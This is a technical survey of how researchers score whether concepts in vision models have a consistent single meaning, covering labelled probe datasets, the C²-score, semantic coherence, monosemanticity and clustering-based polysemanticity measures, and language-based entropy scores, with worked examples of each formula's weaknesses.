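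A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore match the species labels only 82 percent of the time. Bottleneck models match them about 95 percent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can match them this often only by recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes, including those the photograph doesn't show. If so, high concept accuracy under these labels suggests that a model isn't relying only on what is visible.

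The same processing also removes rare attributes. According to *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024), Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. An attribute that distinguishes only two or three species therefore has no label, even though it might be very useful to a classifier.

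### Different labelled images, different explanations

Many explanation methods run a trained model on a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels, and look for labels that correspond to the model's activity. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They applied three methods to a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, running each method once with ADE20K and once with Pascal.

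The first method explains a prediction as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. With ADE20K labels, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while with Pascal labels they were plaything and road.

The second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which of the two datasets it used. One was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from the other dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold for a match.

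The third method, TCAV, finds a vector in the network's activations for each labelled concept. For 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, the vectors found from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Yet each vector recognised its concept well within its own dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the images are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20K's. The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data, but concede that few labelled collections exist. They also tested each method in only one setting, so the size of the effect may differ for other networks.

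Their experiments concern names and vectors, and they did not compute consistency scores. However, a labelled consistency score has the same weakness if calculating it starts with finding the best-matching label. The score would then compare the neuron above with masks of pool tables in one dataset and masks of horses in the other.

Later studies add only a little. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) varied the list of candidate concepts and measured how well the resulting explanations predicted a neuron's activity. The average correlation was highest, at 0.377, with a list of 8,438 concepts. It was 0.356 with 20,000 common English words and 0.338 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

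*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports confirmed names for 32 neurons using SUN2012 images and 19 using ADE20K. The two experiments also used different networks, so we cannot attribute the difference to the images alone. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the probe dataset's effect had not yet been rigorously analyzed.

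### What labels are good for

Labels give a concept a shared meaning. Anyone who uses CUB's beak points means the same thing by "beak" and can settle a disputed case by looking at the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues describe the vocabulary and the rules for annotating it as an "interpretive contract" that a model can satisfy or break. Resemblance between regions alone doesn't provide such a standard.

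Labels also reveal concepts that consistently highlight the wrong place. Aysel and colleagues examined a type of bottleneck model that adds named concepts to a finished classifier. They took the most strongly highlighted twelfth of each photograph and checked whether it contained the centre of the right body part. For the most important concept in each decision, it did so 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for a region of that size placed at random. When they enlarged the region to half the photograph, it contained the centre 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In one case, the map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the bird's leg. A concept that did this in every photograph would count as consistent, and the mistake would be found only by checking against the labels.

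Saralajew and colleagues found a systematic case of this. They built a bottleneck model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace the score to an exact location. They counted a location as correct if it was within 15 percent of the diagonal of a box around the bird from the right part point. When they trained the model on species labels, the location was correct in 80 percent of cases for head attributes but only 18 percent for body attributes. The species labels had encouraged the model to infer attributes of the body, wing and tail from the head, which is the easiest place to recognise a species, and it often did so. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs instead, the location was correct in 59 percent of cases for head attributes and 46 percent for body attributes.

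Labels also have the advantage of not depending on another network. The labeled points in CUB stay the same when new vision models replace old ones, so scores from different years remain comparable in this respect. Human annotators make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same ones as the classifier under test, whereas a second vision model trained on similar images might well do so.

### Why is a replacement hard to find?

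Alshami and colleagues cannot compute EPG for concepts that a model discovered by itself, because nobody has specified where those concepts should appear. Missing labels also make it hard to measure how often a label-free score is wrong, because no dataset records which of a network's thousands of concepts are truly consistent.

Visual similarity is the obvious substitute for part labels, but things that look alike may differ in meaning. A car wheel and a round wall clock have much the same shape, while the eyes of an owl and a fox look quite different. A score based on appearance might therefore rate a concept that alternates between wheels and clocks as consistent, and one that finds the eyes of every animal as inconsistent. The first rating may not even be a mistake, since "round object with a centre" is also a reasonable concept. Annotators make that decision in advance when they label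 parts, but without labels it depends on the model used to measure similarity.

Any such model makes its own errors. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replacing the vision-language model that produced the explanations lowered the average correlation from 0.377 to 0.324, a larger drop than from either change to the list of concepts. Alshami and colleagues warn that a model that describes regions in words can give visually different things the same description. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who rely on DINOv2, acknowledge that its limits in evaluating different kinds of concepts are an open question.

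A score without labels also depends on the choice of images. For example, if a neuron responds to both horses and pool tables, its highlighted regions in a collection of farm photographs would all be horses, and the neuron would look consistent in any comparison of those regions.

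## How does a consistency score without labels work?

The C²-score measures how closely the regions that a concept highlights resemble one another, so it needs no part labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced it with FaCT in October 2025 and computed it on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, it is more likely than a set of farm photographs to contain everything that an inconsistent concept responds to.

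The calculation turns each image into one vector that describes what the concept highlighted in that image, and measures how well these vectors agree. It then subtracts the agreement that a random concept would reach.

### From a photograph to one vector

The vectors come from DINOv2-Small, the smallest version of DINOv2. Using an evaluator model separate from the classifier avoids a circular test. A concept is active wherever the classifier's features point in a certain direction, so those features would be similar across the concept's regions even if a person saw nothing in common between the regions.

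DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 16 by 16 vectors, which is too coarse for small concepts. A beak of 8 by 8 pixels fills only a third of its patch, so the patch's vector describes the beak and the sky around it together. FaCT's attribution maps, by contrast, have a value for every pixel.

For this reason, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues enlarge the grid with LoftUp, a network trained to produce a vector for each pixel. Ordinary enlargement blends neighbouring vectors, which would mix those of the beak with those of the sky. LoftUp also takes the photograph as input, so its vectors can follow the edges of objects. To compare ways of enlarging the grid, the researchers marked a point on a broom and measured how similar every other pixel was to it, in the same photograph and in others. Networks built for the task, including LoftUp, produced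 much sharper similarity maps than the other methods.

In the broom example, the marked point was somewhat similar to everything in LoftUp's features, including the pixels of three unrelated photographs, because the features share an offset. The researchers remove this offset by centring, which means subtracting the dataset's mean vector from the vector at every pixel. This removed most of the similarity to the unrelated photographs. After centring, a cosine similarity of 0 means roughly that two regions are no more alike than two arbitrary regions of the dataset.

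Centring also makes the result depend on the dataset. The mean vector of a bird dataset represents what bird photographs have in common, so subtracting it would leave only their differences. The same two beaks could therefore have a high similarity after subtracting the ImageNet mean and a lower one after subtracting the bird mean.

The next step limits the comparison to what the concept highlighted. Some earlier measures compared whole images or crops. If the strongest photographs for a grass concept all show cows, a comparison of whole images cannot reveal whether the concept responds to the grass or to the cows. The C²-score instead averages the pixel vectors, using the attribution map as weights. If *h*ₚ is the centred vector at pixel *p*, and *a*ₚ is that pixel's share of the map, with all the shares adding up to 1, the vector for the image is

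*e* = Σₚ *a*ₚ *h*ₚ

Suppose that every wheel pixel has the vector (1, 0) and every door pixel has (0, 1). A map with 90 percent of its weight on the wheel and 10 percent on the door gives (0.9, 0.1), whose similarity to a pure wheel is 0.99. An even split gives (0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.71. A little weight outside the wheel therefore barely lowers the similarity. Unlike the part-consistency score, this score doesn't require choosing a box size or cut-off.

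Because of the averaging, the score cannot distinguish a concept for one part from a concept for a fixed combination of parts. For example, a concept that highlights a wheel and a door equally in every photograph produces the same vector each time and counts as perfectly consistent.

### From vectors to a score

Most concepts respond more strongly to some images than to others, and strong responses count for more in the C²-score. The weight *s*ᵢ of image *i* is its share of the concept's total activation. For example, activations of 4, 2, 2 and 2 become weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The concept's consistency is a weighted sum of similarities over all pairs of different images:

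consistency = Σ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order.

If four images each have a weight of 0.25 and any two have a similarity of 0.9, each of the 12 ordered pairs contributes 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.05625, and the consistency is 0.675. This is below 0.9 because the sum leaves out the four pairs that match an image with itself, which hold a quarter of the total weight. For the same reason, four identical regions would score 0.75.

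A short derivation shows how this works in general. Let *u*ᵢ be the vector *e*ᵢ scaled to length 1, and let *m* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ *u*ᵢ be the weighted mean of these unit vectors. The squared length of *m* expands into a sum over every pair, including each image paired with itself. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors, and the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1. It follows that

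‖*m*‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) = consistency + Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

and therefore

consistency = ‖*m*‖² − Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

In the example, ‖*m*‖² is 0.925 and the self-terms add up to 0.25, which again gives 0.675.

The more closely the unit vectors align, the less they cancel out when averaged, so the mean vector *m* is longer and consistency is higher. The identity also saves computation. For a set of 2,500 images, a program only has to add up 2,500 vectors instead of comparing more than six million ordered pairs.

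Because *m* can never be longer than 1, consistency can never exceed 1 − Σᵢ *s*ᵢ². With *n* equally weighted images, this ceiling is 1 − 1/*n*:

| Number of images | Highest possible consistency | Consistency if every pair has a similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.898 |

Unequal weights further lower the highest possible consistency. If one of four images has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the maximum is 0.48.

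How much this matters depends on how many images are used for each concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take the strongest 5 percent of the test images that activate a concept, but at least ten. If fewer than ten activate it, they use them all. They discard concepts active in fewer than five images. A concept active in 200 images therefore gets ten and cannot score above 0.9, while one active in 10,000 gets 500 and can reach almost 1. A concept with only five images loses at least a fifth of its score for a reason unrelated to its consistency.

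Dividing the sum by 1 − Σᵢ *s*ᵢ² would remove the ceiling and turn the 0.675 back into 0.9. The formula in the paper does not include this division, but in slides for a workshop talk, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call the quantity an "average pair-wise cosine similarity", which is accurate only with the division. A new method's scores are comparable with the published ones only if both use the same version, and the choice shifts the scores of rare concepts most.

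### What does the random concept correct?

The last step subtracts the consistency of a random concept. To construct one, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues draw a map of random values and a random threshold for every image, then put these maps through the same calculation as real ones. For a model with *K* concepts,

C²-score = (1/*K*) Σₖ consistencyₖ − consistency of the random concept

Over all of ImageNet, the random concept had a consistency of 0.0005, with almost no variation between three repetitions. When computed within one class at a time, its consistency averaged 0.4008 over the 1,000 classes.

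Photographs of the same class have much in common, so even random pixels from two fox photographs tend to look alike. Centring does not remove this resemblance because it subtracts the mean vector of the whole dataset, not that of the fox photographs. In the identity above, the difference appears in the length of the random concept's mean vector *m*, which is about 0.02 over all of ImageNet and about 0.65 within a class if all images have equal weight.

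The correction matters when one method has a separate set of concepts for each class and another shares its concepts among all classes. A class-specific method might produce a useless fox concept that highlights pixels at random. Its consistency would still be about 0.40, because the evaluation uses only fox photographs. A shared "animal eyes" concept, whose regions come from dozens of species, might reach only 0.35, so without the correction it would rank below the useless one. The correction subtracts 0.40 from the fox concept's score, leaving 0, and 0.0005 from the shared concept's score, leaving about 0.35, so the shared concept correctly ranks higher.

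The same subtraction can penalize good concepts too heavily. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a class-specific concept gets the minimum of ten images. Under the printed formula, its consistency can be at most 0.9, which the subtraction reduces to a score of at most 0.5. FaCT's "fox head" concept is almost as narrow, but it belongs to a shared dictionary. If only 0.0005 is subtracted from its consistency, as its place in that dictionary implies, it could score 0.9. Two methods could then highlight the same regions in the same photographs and receive scores 0.4 apart. One remedy would be to divide each difference by its largest possible value, so that a perfect concept scores 1 under either method.

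The shape of the random maps may add to this severity. If every pixel gets an independent random value, the map covers the whole photograph and the pooled vector is close to the image's average. The 0.40 would then measure how alike whole photographs of a class are. Real concepts usually highlight compact regions. Two such regions placed at random, such as an ear in one photograph and some grass in the next, would probably resemble each other less than whole photographs do, so random patches of realistic size might give a lower baseline.

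The baseline also differs between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Subtracting the overall average baseline from every concept's score would favour classes whose photographs all look alike. This would change how individual concepts compare, but not the mean score of a method with the same number of concepts in every class.

### The published scores

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with the channels of the B-cos networks that FaCT builds on. A channel is one of the numbers that a layer outputs at every position, and treating each channel as a concept is the simplest way to get concepts from a network. The B-cos design makes FaCT's attribution maps exact. The channels and FaCT's concepts share the same network and the same way of computing maps.

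| Network and layer | Dataset | Channels | FaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last of four blocks | ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks | ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third of four blocks | CUB | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last of four blocks | CUB | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts scored higher in every case, while its accuracy was less than 3 percentage points lower on ImageNet and less than 1 point lower on CUB. Because the score averages over all concepts with enough images, it describes the whole dictionary, not only its best concepts. In this respect it is closer to the part-consistency score than to CFM's labelled scores, which use only the best concept for each label.

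FaCT's concepts average 0.37, which is well above chance but far from uniform agreement. The random concept reached 0.40 within single classes, so the regions of FaCT's concepts resemble one another, on average, about as much as randomly weighted pixels from photographs of the same class do. That is a strong result for concepts whose images come from many classes, but a modest one for concepts confined to a single class.

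The rule for selecting images may account for part of the gap between channels and concepts. It takes a percentage of the images in which a concept is active, so concepts that are active more often are scored on more images. A channel that is active in 40,000 images is scored on 2,000, which must come from at least 40 classes because each class has only 50 test images. A FaCT concept that is active in 200 images is scored on ten, which might all show the same breed of dog. The ten strongest images of almost any concept are likely to be more alike than its 2,000 strongest. Some of FaCT's advantage is still legitimate, because responding to fewer things is part of what makes a concept specific. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of images per concept would show how much of the gap remains.

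Scores on CUB and ImageNet aren't comparable, because the networks differ and CUB contains only birds, which gives a concept far fewer ways to respond to unrelated things. The scores for channels in the last block, 0.32 on CUB and 0.09 on ImageNet, therefore don't show that the bird network's channels are more than three times as consistent.

The researchers also compared FaCT with two existing extraction methods, CRAFT and CRP, on the last block of ResNet-50. CRAFT used 16 concepts for each of the 1,000 classes, while CRP treats channels as concepts and traces their activity back to the pixels. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of either method. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with B-cos channels, because the methods differed in more than their concepts. CRAFT and CRP ran on standard ResNet-50 networks, and CRAFT's maps were enlarged from a coarse grid.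 A blurred map mixes the wheel with its surroundings, which can lower the score of a concept that responds only to wheels. CRAFT's concepts also have the larger random baseline, which limits how high they can score.

To check the score, the researchers randomly sampled concepts from different score ranges and displayed their images. Concepts for helmets and muzzles scored high even though they occur in many classes, while visibly mixed concepts scored low. The researchers also compared the scores with ratings from a user study.

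Wittenmayer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FaCT, later used the C²-score to evaluate CFM. On ImageNet, CFM scored 0.465, against 0.298 and 0.295 for two earlier methods. Before extracting concepts, CFM smooths CLIP's features by averaging patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, represents as similar. Concepts learned from such features may suit a DINOv2-based score particularly well. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated evaluator model would show whether CFM's lead depends on this.

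### A simpler score: semantic coherence

The semantic coherence score of Alshami and colleagues starts from the same idea. It also uses the attribution map to pool DINOv2 features into one vector per image, but it enlarges the features with AnyUp, a newer network than LoftUp. It then takes the plain average over all pairs:

coherence = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ, summed over all *i* < *j*

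Because coherence is an average over pairs, four images with pairwise similarities of 0.9 have a coherence of 0.9, and a perfect concept scores 1 however many images it has. For the same features and *n* equally weighted images, the consistency in the C²-score is the coherence multiplied by 1 − 1/*n*.

The lack of activation weights matters more. Semantic coherence covers every image in which a concept is active and counts a faint response as much as a strong one. Suppose a concept responds strongly to ten images of wheels and faintly to 90 assorted images. Any two wheel images have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two wheel images, so the coherence is 0.11. The C²-score's rules would select only the ten wheel images, and with equal weights the consistency would be 0.81.

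Both scores are valid, but they suit different uses. The C²-score indicates whether a concept has a clear meaning where it is strongest, which is useful to someone inspecting its top images. Coherence indicates whether that meaning holds wherever the concept is active at all. This is more useful to someone who sees the concept in the explanation of an arbitrary photograph, although faint responses may contribute little to the model's decision.

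The semantic coherence formula includes neither centring nor a random concept. Leaving out centring may do little harm, because AnyUp's features showed less of the shared offset than LoftUp's in the broom comparison. Leaving out the random concept is a bigger obstacle to interpreting the score. For bottleneck models with human-chosen concepts, Alshami and colleagues restrict the score to images labelled as containing the concept, which makes it a labelled score. Six such models scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on CUB, between 0.42 and 0.45 on PartImageNet, and between 0.34 and 0.40 on Pascal-Part.

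They attribute the lower scores on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part to smaller parts, which the attribution maps cover less precisely. But CUB contains only birds, while the other two datasets mix animals with vehicles and other objects, so random maps would probably also score higher on CUB. Scoring a random concept on each dataset would distinguish between the two explanations and show whether 0.5 on CUB is a good result or close to chance.

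The label-free version takes a model's own concepts as they are. The table below covers five bottleneck models that discover their concepts without labels. CFM, MSAE and DN-CBM use sparse autoencoders. SALF-CBM and D-CBM give every concept a score in every image. The coherence scores come from 5,000 photographs in the MS COCO collection, most of which show several objects. The other two columns use the 2,405 PartImageNet test images, and the times are for one graphics processor.

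| Model | Concepts active per image | Mean coherence | Running time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 256 | 0.349 | 60 |
| CFM | 85 | 0.267 | 8 |
| D-CBM | all | 0.194 | 468 |
| DN-CBM | 616 | 0.185 | 142 |
| SALF-CBM | all | 0.160 | 127 |

MSAE and CFM score highest, which Alshami and colleagues attribute to their shared nested structure. In this structure, a small group of concepts must rebuild the activations alone, and larger groups then add detail. The number of images per concept may also explain the scores. On PartImageNet, DN-CBM uses 1,260 different concepts, and 616 of them are active in an average image. On average, each concept is therefore active in about half of the photographs, or nearly 1,200, compared with about 165 for MSAE and 32 for CFM. A concept that is active in half of all photographs can hardly highlight the same kind of thing in each, and this is even harder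 for a concept with a score in every photograph. But the number of images cannot fully explain the scores, because MSAE scores higher than CFM despite having about five times as many images per concept.

The running times depend mostly on the number of attribution maps. MSAE and DN-CBM both use CLIP features and the same attribution method, but DN-CBM has 2.4 times as many active concepts per image, and its evaluation took 2.4 times as long. CFM was by far the fastest because it has few active concepts and produces maps as part of its normal operation. Comparing the vectors should add little time, because the identity for the squared length of the mean vector also applies to coherence.

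Even the slowest evaluation took less than eight hours of machine time, far less time than annotators spent making the part masks of PartImageNet++. However, the masks can be reused for any number of models, while a label-free score needs new attribution maps for every model, and for every layer if the concepts come from several. The C²-score needs considerably fewer maps because it evaluates only each concept's strongest images.

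Both scores average over pairs, so different kinds of concepts can get the same middling score. Suppose a concept highlights a wheel in 50 photographs and a clock in 50 others. All the wheels have identical vectors, as do all the clocks, but a wheel and a clock have a similarity of 0. Of the 9,900 ordered pairs, 4,900 match two wheels or two clocks, so the coherence is 0.49. A concept whose 100 regions all loosely resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.49 for every pair, gets the same score. Telling the two concepts apart requires checking whether the vectors form separate groups.

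## How else can one test whether a concept has a single meaning?

The wheel-and-clock concept had two groups of equal size, but an average over pairs can also hide a second meaning when the groups are unequal. Suppose a share *p* of a concept's regions belongs to one group and the rest to another. If *w* is the similarity within each group and *b* the similarity between the groups, then for a large number of images

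coherence ≈ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] *w* + 2*p*(1 − *p*) *b*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that two regions picked at random come from the same group. For the original wheels and clocks (*p* = 0.5, *w* = 1, *b* = 0), the formula gives a coherence of 0.5. If wheels and clocks have a similarity of 0.4, perhaps because both are round, the coherence rises to 0.7. If they have nothing in common but only one region in ten is a clock, the coherence is 0.82, even though anyone who reads the concept as "wheel" will be wrong about one photograph in ten.

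### Scoring whole images

A related score compares whole images instead of highlighted regions. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it for single neurons, where a monosemantic neuron responds to one thing and a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated things. They rescale a neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1 and compute a feature vector for each image with DINOv2. If *a*ᵢ is the rescaled activation on image *i* and *v*ᵢ is that image's vector, the monosemanticity score is

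MS = Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) / Σ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ, with both sums over all *i* ≠ *j*

The researchers presumably divided by the total weight, although the formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs. With the printed formula, any neuron that is inactive on most images would score close to 0, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00.

In CLIP's last layer, the original neurons had an average score of 0.01, while neurons in sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's type and size. Even an autoencoder with no more neurons than the original layer had better scores for about 90 percent of its neurons. In a user study, people compared the top images of two neurons and chose the more focused neuron. Their choice matched the score in 79 percent of cases.

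A high mean score can come with a less accurate reconstruction of the model's activations. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active neuron per image, the mean score was 0.37, but the autoencoder captured only 31 percent of the variation in CLIP's activations. With 50 active neurons, it captured 75 percent and the mean score fell to 0.07. Very high scores can also be misleading, because a neuron that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, however little it contributes to an explanation.

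The score also favours narrow concepts over broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder with nested groups of neurons on photographs of plants and animals, and matched the group sizes to the levels of biological classification, from kingdoms down to families. The three neurons in the first group had an average score of 0.06, and those in the last group averaged 0.24. A neuron for "plant" would have a single meaning, but its score would be low because mosses and oak trees look so different.

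The monosemanticity score also cannot distinguish two tight groups from one loose group, because it is a weighted average over pairs. And since it uses no attribution maps, it cannot distinguish a neuron for grass from one for cows if grass and cows appear together.

### Looking for separate groups

Clustering addresses the problem directly. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, took the 100 images that most strongly activate a neuron, cropped each to the part that mattered to the neuron, and computed CLIP features for the crops. They then used *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. With two clusters, they measured

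separation = mean distance between crops in different clusters − mean distance between crops in the same cluster

A large difference indicates two distinct meanings. In an image classifier, one neuron responded to both lipstick and boars, and another to both shaggy dogs and mazes.

Dreyer and colleagues also looked for the two meanings inside the network. For each of the 100 images, they calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation, then clustered the images by these contributions. If dogs and mazes activate the neuron through different neurons in that layer, their images should form separate clusters, and each cluster can then serve as a "virtual" neuron. Measured by CLIP distances, this method separated the crops better than clustering the layer's own activations, and almost as well as clustering DINOv2 features.

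The lists of contributions could help show whether the wheel-and-clock concept has one meaning or two. If wheels and clocks activate it through the same lower neurons for round outlines, the network may be treating them as one kind of thing. Activation through different neurons would strengthen the case for two meanings. Comparing how the regions look cannot distinguish these cases.

The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which Alshami and colleagues introduced alongside semantic coherence, also uses clustering, but it does not fix the number of clusters in advance. The calculation has five steps:

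1. Take the 15 images in which the concept is strongest.
2. Compute one vector per image by pooling DINOv2 features with the attribution map as weights, as for semantic coherence.
3. Sort the vectors with *k*-means into two, three, four, five and six clusters, and discard any result with a cluster below a minimum size.
4. Calculate the silhouette score of each remaining result and keep the highest.
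5. Call the concept polysemantic if this score reaches a threshold τ.

The VPS of a model is the share of its concepts that are polysemantic by this test. If *s*ₖ is the best silhouette score of concept *k*, and there are *K* concepts,

VPS(τ) = (1/*K*) Σₖ **1**[*s*ₖ ≥ τ]

The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. If *a* is its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the point's silhouette is

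(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 if the division is arbitrary.

Suppose a concept's 15 strongest images show eight wheels and seven clocks. Any two wheels have a cosine similarity of 0.98, as do any two clocks, while a wheel and a clock have a similarity of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.2 and 1. With two clusters, every point has a silhouette of (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8, so VPS counts the concept as polysemantic at any threshold up to 0.8. Now suppose a second concept's 15 regions all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. Every distance is 1, so *a* equals *b* however one divides the regions. The silhouette is therefore 0, and VPS counts the concept as monosemantic.

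Semantic coherence ranks the two concepts in the opposite order. Of the 105 pairs in the first concept, 49 contain two wheels or two clocks and 56 contain a wheel and a clock, so its coherence is 0.72. The second concept's coherence is only 0.5. VPS therefore detects when a concept's regions split into distinct groups, but not when they are only vaguely related. Even a concept whose regions have nothing in common could pass as monosemantic, because its regions form no clusters.

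### How VPS and coherence rank the same models

Alshami and colleagues also computed VPS, with a threshold of 0.10, for the five bottleneck models whose coherence they measured on MS COCO. Unlike coherence, VPS is better when it is lower.

| Model | VPS, in percent | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1 | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1 | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5 | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7 | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2 | 0.160 |

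The same two models are weakest on both scores, but the order of the other three differs. CFM has the fewest polysemantic concepts, while MSAE has the highest coherence. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.7, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate.

One reason for the difference is that VPS counts concepts while coherence averages their scores. On the three datasets with part labels, MSAE's concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent, and their scores varied more than any other model's. If the same is true on MS COCO, its highly coherent concepts could raise its mean coherence without reducing the number of divided concepts.

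The choice of images matters even more for D-CBM, which ranks second on VPS despite a coherence of only 0.194. Because D-CBM scores every concept in every photograph, its coherence includes thousands of weak responses, while VPS uses only the 15 images with the strongest responses. Alshami and colleagues attribute D-CBM's high VPS rank to how it builds each concept from a cluster of similar image regions. Both explanations may be right, and computing coherence on the same 15 images would show how much the choice of images contributes.

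Rare concepts could also affect the order. Alshami and colleagues label a concept "uncertain" if it has too few usable images or no valid clustering. VPS divides by the total number of concepts, so an uncertain concept lowers the score just as a monosemantic one does. This would favour models with many rare concepts, such as CFM. Reporting the share of uncertain concepts next to VPS, as Alshami and colleagues recommend, would reveal the effect.

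The threshold of 0.10 is low, since a common rule of thumb is that an average silhouette below 0.25 indicates no substantial grouping. Taking the best of up to five clusterings also makes it easier to exceed a low threshold by chance. Alshami and colleagues therefore report VPS over a range of thresholds for the datasets with part labels. CFM and MSAE have the lowest scores on these datasets, most clearly at low thresholds, while at strict thresholds few concepts of any model count as polysemantic. VPS has no baseline from random regions, which would show how many concepts cross each threshold by chance.

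Fifteen images may also be too few to reveal a less common second meaning. Suppose that one in ten of a concept's strong responses is to a clock. If the top 15 were a random sample of these responses, there would be a 21 percent chance of including no clock and a 34 percent chance of including exactly one, which cannot form a cluster if the minimum size is two. VPS would therefore miss the second meaning more than half the time. The small sample does keep the running time predictable. On PartImageNet's test images, VPS took between 35 and 52 minutes per model, varying far less than coherence did.

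Finally, a cluster groups regions that look similar, so it need not correspond to a separate meaning. If some of a wheel concept's strongest images show wheels from the side and others show them from the front, the two views may form separate clusters. Whether two clusters are two meanings or one depends on what people would call the regions.

### Describing the regions in words

In *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts With Objects and Language*, Leemann and colleagues (2022) assign words to automatically discovered concepts and use those words to judge how intelligible each concept is. Their framework, SOLaCE, can take its words from a list of objects or from a broader vocabulary with more abstract terms. SOLaCE agreed closely with people's sense of coherence, based on 2,600 human ratings of concepts that the researchers collected. It could improve on purely visual measures even when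 the vocabulary contained only objects. This makes sense for a concept such as "animal eyes", because the same words describe all its regions even though they look different.

Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE) instead measures how varied the descriptions of a concept's regions are. In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat each channel of a network as a concept and represent it by 15 image patches with the relevant regions highlighted. They prompt GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to find what at least five of the patches have in common, and then to describe every patch in three words. The words may refer to an object, a colour, a texture, a material or any of nine other kinds of property. A second language model merges words with the same meaning, such as "fence" and "barrier".

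This yields 45 words per concept, some of them repeated. If *k* different words remain after merging and word *i* occurs *n*ᵢ times,

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (45 + *pad*)

CPE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln(*k* + *pad*)

The *pad* corrects the score of concepts with fewer than 15 different words. Yu and colleagues add invented words, each with a count of 1, until there are 15. Without them, a perfectly uniform concept would get a CPE of 1, the worst possible score. If all 15 patches received the same three words, each word would have a share of one third, and three equal shares give the maximum entropy for three words.

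The correction solves this problem only in part, as a few invented cases show:

| Descriptions of the 15 patches | CPE |
|---|---|
| All 45 words merge into one | 0.43 |
| "Wheel, round, rubber" for every patch | 0.70 |
| "Wheel, round, rubber" for eight patches, "clock, round, dial" for seven | 0.80 |
| "Wheel" for every patch, plus two words that occur nowhere else | 0.85 |
| 45 different words | 1.00 |

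CPE can therefore never fall below 0.43, and a flawless wheel concept with a consistent three-word description scores 0.70. The fourth case is the most troubling, because every patch shows a wheel but the concept scores worse than the mixture of wheels and clocks. This case is realistic, since GPT-4o is instructed to add words specific to a patch when there are fewer than three common ones. CPE thus depends on both how many meanings the concept has and how much there is to say about the patches.

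In the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 1. A channel that responded mostly to sharks and water scored 0.81, and a more mixed one scored 0.95. In a 152-layer network with four stages, channels averaged 18.3 different words in the third stage and 12.7 in the last. The researchers read this as a sign that the last stage has clearer concepts.

Deeper networks had higher CPE with patches chosen using CRP, but lower CPE with patches chosen by activation alone. So whether deeper networks appear to have concepts with more mixed meanings depends on how the patches are chosen.

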